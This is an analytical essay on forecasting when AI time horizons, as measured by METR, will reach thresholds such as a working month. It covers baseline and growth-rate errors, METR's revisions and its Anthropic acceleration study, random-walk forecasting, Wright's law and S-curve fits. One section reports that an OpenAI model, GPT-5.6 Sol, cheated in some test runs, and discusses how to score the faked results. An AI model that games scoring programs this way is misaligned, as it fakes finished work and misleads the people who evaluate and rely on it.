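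The baseline's date can also be wrong, and no logarithm reduces that error, so a date that is three months off moves the forecast by three months. Forecasters usually use a model's release date, but companies use their models before releasing them. For its study of Anthropic, METR looked at the day a model became available to most of the company's employees. A forecaster who counts from that day is predicting when a capability will exist inside a company, which may be months before anyone outside can use it. Mixing the two kinds of date is worse because it distorts the measured growth rate. If old models are dated by release and new ones by internal availability three months earlier, a year's progress seems to have taken nine months.

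### One model with three baselines

In June 2026, METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated in some of its test runs. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and 270 hours if they count as successes. If the horizon doubles every 122 days, it would reach one working month in more than 15 months from the first baseline and in five months from the second. The third baseline is already longer than a working month.

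METR did not consider these figures robust, and two of them are far above 16 hours, the point at which its readings became unreliable. Better data would make each figure more precise, but the forecaster would still have to choose among them because they describe different things. An employer who wants finished work should count a faked result as a failure. Someone worried about what the model could do if it worked honestly may find that too strict, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the faked runs as successes is reasonable only for a forecast of how often models will get past a scoring program. The rule for counting faked results has to suit the threshold. If 167 hours means a month of usable work, a baseline that counts faked results as successes will make the forecast date too early.

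### Values that change after publication

A model's published horizon can change when METR revises its task suite or its analysis. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. In March, METR corrected an error in its analysis, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Joel Becker's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 14 and a half hours, but METR's page lists 12. His figure probably predates the correction.

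The new values in January were mostly within the old confidence intervals, so anyone who took those intervals seriously had little reason to be surprised. The revision also narrowed some intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the new one. In a forecast that starts from this model, that change moves the earliest plausible date almost four months closer to the central one.

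The software that runs the tests also had some effect on the estimates. METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old set of tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, while the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Random variation between runs accounts for part of these differences, and METR attributes only a small share of its revisions to the change of software.

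With all the changes so far expressed as factors, their effects on a crossing date look like this:

| Change in the baseline | Factor | Doublings | Shift at 122 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March correction, at its largest | 1.25 | 0.3 | 39 days |
| GPT-5, January revision | 1.55 | 0.6 | 77 days |
| GPT-4 of November 2023, January revision | 2.4 | 1.2 | 151 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from 12 to 66 hours | 5.5 | 2.5 | 300 days |
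| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 to 270 hours | 24 | 4.6 | 559 days |

The revisions also raised the estimated rate of past growth, because they lowered the values for older models and raised those for newer ones. Between the GPT-4 of November 2023 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold according to the old values and 59-fold according to the new, or four doublings versus almost six in 21 months. Those two models are an extreme pair. Across all models since 2023, the revisions shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131.

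A usable baseline therefore needs a version and a date, as in "Claude Opus 4.6, 50% horizon, 11 hours 59 minutes, Time Horizon 1.1, as corrected in March 2026". Without them, a later reader who finds a different number on METR's chart cannot tell whether the forecaster made a mistake or METR revised its estimate.

### The reference period in METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the most important recent claim that depends on a reference period. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They stressed that this estimate was uncertain,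 and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

Their main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores, which they measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 1.9 is one rate divided by another, so it can be high because Anthropic became much faster or because it was slow before. METR itself warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores rose by 10 points a year in the reference period and now rise by 19. If a more typical earlier pace was 13.6 points a year, the acceleration shrinks from 1.9 to 1.4, though the models still gain 19 points a year. The reference period therefore matters to a forecaster who expects the acceleration to continue, but it doesn't change the date for one who extends the current pace.

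METR found a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case pooling all developers' scores could be misleading.

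Counting unreleased models raises the estimate of acceleration. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer models make a lasting change more plausible. Including them also requires more trust in Anthropic, because METR took their scores from the company's records and neither asked for nor received access to the models.

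METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains. It does not cover uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1, which means hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

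The composition of the index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Claude Mythos's results on two versions of the index. Outside estimates on Epoch's version put the model on the existing trend, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. The same release therefore shows either no acceleration or a threefold one. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks (tasks in which the model carries out many steps by itself). He prefers it for that reason, since those skills matter more for speeding up AI research.

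All this makes it risky to attach much importance to a factor of 2. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If the earlier pace had been 2% lower, the same indicator would have exceeded 2. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

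### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also omits the full description of the data METR received.

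Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors a road map if published. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

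The redactions don't make the factor of two wrong, and METR's staff saw much more than the benchmark scores. But outsiders can't work out how much the hidden evidence should narrow the range of 1.1 to 2.9. They also can't use the study to forecast when a capability will arrive, because a ratio between two rates doesn't give the level of capability or the current pace.

### A hundredfold error

Defenders of extrapolation can accept baseline errors much larger than tenfold. If AI were a hundred times worse at real work than at METR's tasks, the true baseline for Claude Opus 4.6 would be about seven minutes instead of 12 hours. Correcting for this would add 6.6 doublings (log2(100)), which take 2.2 years at 122 days each. The forecast date for reaching a working month would move from mid-May 2027 to early August 2029, so an error of this size does little to support a forecast in the 2040s.

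The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the growth rate. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, METR's January figure for models since 2024, a hundredfold error in the baseline shifts the forecast date by 1.6 years. If it doubles every 207 days, the same error shifts the date by 3.8 years.

It also depends on both measures growing at the same rate. Say that the benchmark horizon doubles every d days, that the horizon on real work is k times lower, and that it doubles every D days. Real work then reaches the threshold later than the benchmark by

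D × log2(k) + (D − d) × log2(threshold / benchmark baseline).

If D equals d, the second term is zero and the delay reduces to d × log2(k). If the horizon on real work instead doubles every 244 days, half as fast as on the benchmark, the first term is 4.4 years and the second is 1.3. The same hundredfold gap then causes a delay of 5.7 years instead of 2.2, and the horizon on real work reaches a working month in late January 2033. The second term grows as the threshold rises.

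The evidence on whether the rates are equal is mixed. METR's similar trends in other domains suggest they are, but Naam's widening gap between benchmarks and real research suggests they are not. Lee also thinks measured capabilities may diverge from the ones people care about as tasks get longer, because long jobs tend to involve other people and changing goals. One comparison between a benchmark and a workplace can't resolve this, because it measures the gap only once. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison some months later, with the same kinds of work, to see whether the two still differ by the same factor.

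## How to estimate a growth rate and the range of dates it gives

Two readings of the same quantity on different dates are enough to calculate a growth rate. In Lee's rounded figures for METR's chart, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. But an error in either reading directly affects the calculated rate, so forecasters usually fit a line to all the readings they have.

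### Fitting a line to the logarithms

To get a straight line, the forecaster first takes the base-2 logarithm of each reading. Four of the models Lee lists are enough to show the procedure:

| Model | Months since March 2023 (t) | Horizon in minutes | log2 of the horizon (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| o1 | 21 | 40 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 180 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 720 | 9.5 |

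The usual choice is the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With t̄ and ȳ for the averages of t and y, its slope is

Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)².

Here the slope is 0.207 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 1/0.207, or 4.8 months. This fit is only a demonstration, whereas METR fits many more models. Taking logarithms first also keeps the newest models from dominating the fit. A 10% error on Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 72 minutes, 18 times GPT-4's entire horizon, so a curve fitted to the raw minutes would almost ignore the older models.

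Leaving out GPT-4 moves the start of the window from March 2023 to December 2024 and reduces the doubling time from 4.8 months to 3.4. A shorter window reflects a change of pace sooner, but each reading has more influence on the slope. If one reading changes by Δ doublings, the slope changes by Δ × (t − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)², and the denominator shrinks quickly as the window gets shorter. With all four models, moving Claude Opus 4.6's reading from the bottom of its interval (5 hours) to the top (66 hours) changes the doubling time from 5.5 months to 3.9. Without GPT-4, the same move changes it from 4.7 months to 2.2.

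Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

An error in one measurement can also affect both the baseline and the growth rate. In the worked case, Claude Opus 4.6 is the baseline and also the last point in most of the recent fits. If its true horizon was 5 hours, the baseline was too high and the growth rate too fast, and both errors make the forecast too early. On the three-model fit, a horizon of one working month is 13 months away with a 12-hour baseline. It is 17 months away if the baseline is corrected to 5 hours, and 24 months away if the growth rate is corrected too.

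### METR's doubling times and their windows

METR has published several doubling times for its 50% horizon. The last column applies each to the worked case, in which the horizon grows from 12 to 167 hours.

| Source | Window or task suite | Doubling time | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | models of 2019–2025, original suite | 207 days | April 2028 |
| METR, January 2026 | models since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | June 2027 (March to October) |
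| METR, January 2026 | models since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 update, with much longer tasks | 3.6 months (110 days) | March 2027 |

The worked case uses 122 days, which gives May 2027. The earliest and latest central dates are almost 15 months apart, although one organisation produced all the rates and every row uses the same baseline.

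Some of this spread comes from the time windows and some from the tasks. Starting in 2023 on the old suite lowers the doubling time from 207 days to 165, and switching to the new suite and analysis lowers it to 131. Leaving out the 2023 models lowers it further, to 89. In its January post, METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It also warns that it cannot compare the two suites over the whole period, because it did not re-estimate any model from before 2023.

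The interval of 107 to 161 days contains neither 89 nor 207 days. Such an interval covers the uncertainty within one window but not the uncertainty from the choice of window, which matters more here. A forecaster who quotes only the interval gets a range of about seven months for the crossing date, half the range that the different windows produce.

Ajeya Cotra had to make this choice in January 2026, for the forecasts she reviews in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Because the recent pace might have been faster than the 2019–2025 trend, she raised her median for the end of the year from somewhat less than 20 hours to 24, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, was at 5 hours. Reaching 40 hours by the end of 2026 would take three doublings in 13 months, or one every 4.4 months. She had therefore given little weight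 to a trend as fast as the four-month doubling time in METR's chart, since even her 80th percentile assumed slower growth.

### How an error in the rate moves the date

The time from the baseline date to the crossing date is d × N, where d is the doubling time and N is the number of doublings still to go. If the estimate of d is wrong by Δd, the crossing date moves by

Δd × N.

An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date further with every doubling needed to reach the threshold, whereas an error in the baseline shifts it by the same number of days however distant the threshold is.

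| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days | At 122 days | At 207 days | Earliest to latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 | 7 months |
| 167 hours | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 | 15 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 | 29 months |

For the working-month threshold, a 26% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date as much as a baseline that is off by a factor of two. For the working-year threshold, a 14% error does the same. The latest measurement therefore matters most when forecasting a nearby threshold, and the growth rate matters most for a distant one.

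All of this assumes that the quantity will keep growing at exactly the same pace after the forecast begins. Real technologies grow faster in some years than in others, and this variation adds a separate error to the forecast date even when the average rate is known exactly.

### Progress as a random walk

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2015) worked out how large that error should be and tested the answer on historical data. They study the cost of technologies, so progress means a fall in cost. They use natural logarithms, in which a change of −0.10 a year is a fall of about 10%.

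An ordinary fitted line treats each year's deviation as temporary:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and e is the deviation in that year only. A shortage that raises the cost this year has no effect on next year's. Farmer and Lafond replace this with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Each year's cost is the previous year's cost changed by the drift μ and a random shock n. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. Shocks accumulate. If a shortage raises the cost, the next decline starts from that higher cost.

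The two models also imply different starting points. The line through the four AI models above passes through 8 hours in February 2026, while the reading for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Starting from the line puts the forecast date for the working month nearly three months later than starting from the latest reading, as the random walk does. The worked case also starts from the latest reading. For costs, Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods. But METR's readings are much noisier than most prices, and measurement noise does not accumulate, so there is a good argument for starting an AI forecast somewhere between the line and the latest reading.

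To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The variance of the error, in log units squared, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year brings a new one, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years contribute τ × K². This term remains even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

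The second term comes from estimating the drift as an average over m years, which is typically wrong by K/√m. Over the τ years of the forecast, that error adds up to τ × K/√m, and squaring this gives K² × τ²/m. Before squaring, this is the rate error from the previous table, which grows in proportion to τ. The two terms are equal when τ = m. When the forecast covers more years than the record, the uncertain rate contributes the larger error.

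The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, K, from the same m years of changes. Measuring errors in units of this estimate multiplies Farmer and Lafond's expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years of changes and close to 1 for long records.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. The remaining 53, many of them industrial chemicals, range from milk, whose cost fell about 2% a year, to DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year.

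In a hindcast, the forecaster picks a past year and forecasts later years using only the data available then. Farmer and Lafond did this for every technology and every possible year, each time using just the latest five yearly changes to forecast all the later years in the record. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool results for technologies as different as milk and DNA sequencing.

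The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to correlated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another one. They let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and the variance becomes

K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)].

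With θ = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula. Setting θ = 0.63 fits the pooled errors well across all 20 years. For long records and distant forecasts, this value multiplies the variance by about 1.9, which makes the standard error almost 40% larger. The individual cost series suggest a θ of only about 0.25, which Farmer and Lafond tested and rejected as too small to explain the errors. So 0.63 may partly correct for other faults in the model, and they say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

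The hindcasts also provide some evidence on which window to choose. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 years to 16, their errors in forecasting costs shrank by roughly the amount expected if each technology's drift were constant. By that standard, the default for METR's chart would be the long window, with its doubling time of 207 days, and a forecaster who prefers 89 days needs specific evidence that the pace of AI has changed.

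For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few records are long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond chose which technologies to keep by looking at their complete records, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones would improve. The hindcasts therefore probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it would have been in practice.

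### From an error in cost to a range of dates

Suppose a cost falls by 0.10 a year in log units, with a volatility of 0.15, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. After another 20 years the expected fall is 2.0, which leaves the cost at 14% of today's. The future shocks contribute τ = 20 to the formula, and the uncertain drift contributes τ²/m = 400/20 = 20. The standard error is therefore 0.15 × √(20 + 20) ≈ 0.95.

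A standard error of 0.95 is a factor of 2.6 in cost, so the range within one standard error of the forecast runs from 5% to 35% of today's cost. The technology's cost normally takes nine and a half years to fall by that factor. Correcting for correlated shocks raises the standard error to 1.28, which is equivalent to almost 13 years of normal progress.

Suppose some product becomes competitive once the cost falls to a threshold of 14% of today's level. A single line crosses that threshold in year 20. The random walk gives many possible paths, each with its own crossing date. One can find the chance that the cost is below the threshold in any given year by dividing the expected distance past the threshold by that year's standard error and looking up the result in a table of the normal distribution.

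| Years from now | Chance of being below the threshold, independent shocks | Same, correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 10% |
| 15 | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 78% | 71% |
| 40 | 89% | 81% |
| 60 | 96% | 90% |

The distribution is lopsided. Adding and subtracting nine and a half years would give a range from about year 10 to year 30, but the chance passes 16% in year 13 and does not pass 84% until year 35. With correlated shocks those years are 11 and 44. The late side is longer because the error keeps growing, so a technology that has not crossed by year 20 has an even less certain future ahead of it. (A cost can fall below the threshold and rise above it again, so the first crossing tends to come a little earlier than these figures suggest.)

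Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels. They had 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and they used θ = 0.63. The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt. Their formula gives a median of about 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Solar panels had become about 2,330 times cheaper since 1956, but they still estimated about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

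The same formula can be used to forecast when solar will become cheaper than a rival. If the rival costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and its cost stays constant, solar's cost has to fall by a factor of three, or 1.1 log units. That takes 11 years at the estimated rate, which puts the crossing in 2024. The formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018 and a 78% chance in 2033. Fluctuations in the rival's cost would widen the range of crossing dates without changing its midpoint.

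### Wright's law

A rate per year hides an assumption about production. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In symbols, cost = a × X^(−w), where X is the number of units ever made, a is a constant, and w measures how strongly costs respond to experience. If X grows exponentially at a rate g, then

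log(cost) = constant − w × g × t.

Plotted against time, this is a straight line, as in Moore's law, but its slope is the product of two factors. One of them, g, depends on how fast the industry is expanding.

Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. Reaching 14% of today's cost then takes nine doublings. If production doubles every two years, that is 18 years. If the market matures and each doubling takes four years, it is 36 years, even though each doubling still cuts the cost by 20%. Someone who had measured only the yearly fall in cost would see the trend break without knowing why.

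Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart in past data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both with hindcasts and found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better. When one law was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is expected if production grew exponentially, as Farmer and Lafond report it roughly did for most of the technologies in their data. The laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes.

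American military production in the Second World War offers a better test, because the government decided how much to build largely without regard to price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) attributes about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and about half to the passage of time. On that evidence, slower production growth would slow the fall in costs without stopping it. The study is from a group at Oxford, and Lafond (2025) surveys a decade of research there in *Forecasting technological progress*.

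To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster must also forecast production, which may be as uncertain as future cost. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, with 90% probability. The upper figure is 16 times the lower one, or four doublings. If cumulative production were uncertain by the same factor, and each doubling cut costs by 20%, the cost at the low end of the production range would be 2.4 times the cost at the high end.

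Growth in the time horizons of AI models may similarly depend on spending. If progress comes from spending more on computing power and research, the doubling time of 122 days reflects the past pace of spending growth and would change if that pace changed.

### How much of this applies to AI

The general results apply to any noisy trend, but the numbers are harder to transfer from one trend to another. Errors grow the further ahead the forecast date is, and a short record makes the growth rate uncertain. A forecast should therefore give a distribution of dates, with a longer tail on the late side.

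A short record makes the growth rate hard to estimate. Farmer and Lafond's shortest usable window was four yearly changes. With three, the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes, divides by zero, so the expected squared error is infinite. In January 2026, METR's series "since 2023" contained about three years of change, and the series "since 2024" about two. METR has many models within those years, which helps with estimating volatility. But in a random walk the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so even a dozen extra models released in between add almost nothing to what is known about the rate.

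Time horizons also have more measurement error than prices. A price is close to a direct observation, whereas the latest time horizons have intervals several doublings wide. If one reading is too high by chance, the next increase will probably look small, which is the opposite of the correlation that Farmer and Lafond found in costs. Using the model with the longest measured horizon as a baseline makes this worse, because that model is more likely than the others to have a reading that is too high by chance.

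Farmer and Lafond were also able to check their method by pooling data from 53 technologies. Nobody has a comparable collection of long, consistent AI measures. One may become available, since INET Oxford, where Lafond works, plans to study how AI spreads and how its capabilities improve.

Their results still allow a rough estimate. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. In a straight-line fit across the 53 technologies, volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A horizon that doubles every 122 days grows by 2.1 log units a year, two and a half times as fast as DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data. Extending the straight line that far gives a volatility of 1.6, and a curved fit that Farmer and Lafond also report gives about 0.9. With a seven-year record and a threshold 15 months away, the standard error of the crossing date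 is eleven months using the straight-line fit and six months using the curved fit.

That range is very crude, because it extrapolates a relation found in cost data far beyond that data and applies it to a different kind of quantity. It also leaves out the correlation between shocks and the uncertainty in the baseline, and including them would probably widen it. Even with the smaller figure, "mid-May 2027" becomes roughly a two-in-three chance of a date between late 2026 and late 2027, or somewhat later.

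## Whether the growth rate will stay constant

The width of that range comes from random variation around an average pace. The calculation's fourth premise is that this average never changes. That premise fails if the doubling time gets longer or shorter.

A forecaster can still calculate a crossing date if the growth rate changes. On any day when the doubling time is d days, the quantity completes 1/d of a doubling. It crosses the threshold when the sum of these fractions since the baseline date reaches log2(threshold / baseline). Suppose the doubling time in the worked case stays at 122 days until the end of 2027, then doubles to 244 days. The date for a working month remains mid-May 2027, because the horizon reaches that length before the change. The date for a working year moves from late July 2028 to mid-February 2029.

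### Growth towards a ceiling

The usual model of slowing growth is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + 2^(−(t − t0) / d)).

L is the ceiling, d is the doubling time at the start, and t0 is the date of the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Before the inflection point, the quantity gains more each month than the month before, and afterwards it gains less. The percentage growth rate, however, falls from the start. When the quantity has reached a share p of its ceiling, the rate is 1 − p times its original value. At the inflection point, the rate has halved and the quantity has less than one doubling left.

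Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly

y(t) ≈ L × 2^((t − t0) / d).

If the ceiling L doubles and the inflection point t0 moves later by one doubling time, the exponential approximation to the early part of the logistic curve stays the same. Forecasters can therefore estimate the doubling time from early readings, but they can't tell whether the curve has a low ceiling and an early inflection point or a high ceiling and a late one.

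The worked case shows how little the ceiling affects early data. All three curves below pass through 12 hours in February 2026 and start with a doubling time of 122 days:

| Ceiling | February 2025 | February 2026 | Mid-May 2027 | Late July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 1,200 hours | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 148 hours | 753 hours |
| 120 hours | 1.6 hours | 12 hours | 73 hours | 114 hours |

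In February 2025 the highest and lowest curves are less than ten minutes apart, a gap too small for any time-horizon measurement to detect. By July 2028 the highest is almost 18 times the lowest, and the curve with the lowest ceiling never reaches a time horizon of one working month.

### Predicting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemiologists know much more about what causes their curves than AI forecasters do, and they still find turning points hard to predict. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of COVID-19 to Spain's official case counts up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the lockdown. The model tracks people as they catch the disease, recover or die, and enter or leave confinement.

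The model fitted the past well, but the epidemic flattened at one edge of its 95% range and kept growing exponentially at the other. The lockdown brought about a peak in only 26% of the outcomes compatible with the data. Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April.

The 26% may not have been a mistake. On 30 March, the day after the last data point, Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, and Castro and colleagues think this may have helped stop the spread. A curve fitted to earlier cases could not reflect that decision.

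Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues fitted their model to the growing phase of artificial, error-free case counts, they again got a wide range of possible futures, and adding more days of data did not always narrow it. They also warn against treating a bend in the curve as a sign of an approaching peak, because in their model confinement bends the curve whether it ends the epidemic or only slows its exponential growth. A slowdown in METR's chart would be ambiguous in the same way.

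Forecasters can often recognise a turning point soon after it has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in Toronto in 2003, found that its method could detect the outbreak's three turning points five to ten days after they happened. One of them marked a second wave, which began after the first had levelled off. One day after the last turning point, the method estimated 223 eventual cases, with a range of 200 to 247. The estimate later settled at about 249, just outside that range.

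### An S-curve for AI

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau just as well as exponential growth. METR's original paper had also considered an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art when released, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

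A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The curve passes close to both estimates, so with an inflection date between the two releases, its ceiling must be between about three and four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues report that their S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Most of this advantage comes from how they measured errors. They fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. They then compared the two by their errors in the horizons, which the older models barely affect. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, and that they tested the curves on the data they had used to fit them.

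They also offer an explanation for the shape. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning).

"Base" is what a language model can do after ordinary training. "Reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through a problem step by step before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ1 and γ2 set the size of each part's contribution. When the curves are fitted to METR's data, the inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning part. On this account, base capabilities had begun to level off just as reasoning took over, and the total continued to look exponential.

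Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves behaves this way in general. While all the technologies are early, their growth rates add up. As each one matures, its contribution to growth disappears, until the total levels off. A fixed set of technologies therefore produces slower and slower percentage growth, and only a new breakthrough can restore the pace. Kurzweil also describes growth as successive S-curves but expects the next technology to arrive in time. The disagreement is about inventions that nobody has made yet, so METR's data can't settle it.

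The two models also disagree about when growth slows. One has its inflection point in June 2025, while the other stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. As in the Spanish epidemic, the same data are compatible with very different turning points.

### Alexander's reply and the default rule

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He agrees that every exponential ends eventually, but says people keep announcing that the end is now. His examples include official solar forecasts and the United Nations' projections of birth rates, which kept predicting that a steady decline was about to level off. His main example is the paper by Ge and colleagues, for which he shows a chart where the next model released after their analysis is far above their curve.

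METR's measurements support him. The newest model in the analysis dates from 19 November 2025, so it leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four days before the date on the preprint and had a measured horizon of 12 hours. That is far above the ceiling of four and a half hours, which would rise only to about seven if it were increased by 55%, as GPT-5's estimate was under METR's new task suite. The exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original 138 minutes gives only about four hours for February 2026, so growth had sped up rather than stayed constant.

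One reading with an interval of 5 to 66 hours would be weak evidence against the S-curve. A plateau is harder to reconcile with later results, including METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 and the report that GPT-6 Astra can do about a week's work.

Ge and colleagues described their preprint as an alternative to consider, and said that later data should decide between the models. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still claims that the inflection point has passed and does not mention the newer AI models. It also repeats that the paper aims to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the failure of an S-curve doesn't refute their fragility.

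To estimate how long a trend will last when nobody understands its cause, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so he expects it to last roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance that it lasts less than two more.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's lifetime. If the trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least y more is then

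a / (a + y).

With a = 7 and y = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves Alexander's 22%. The median is seven more years. The mean is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long lifetimes, so Alexander's phrase "on average" is wrong if read literally.

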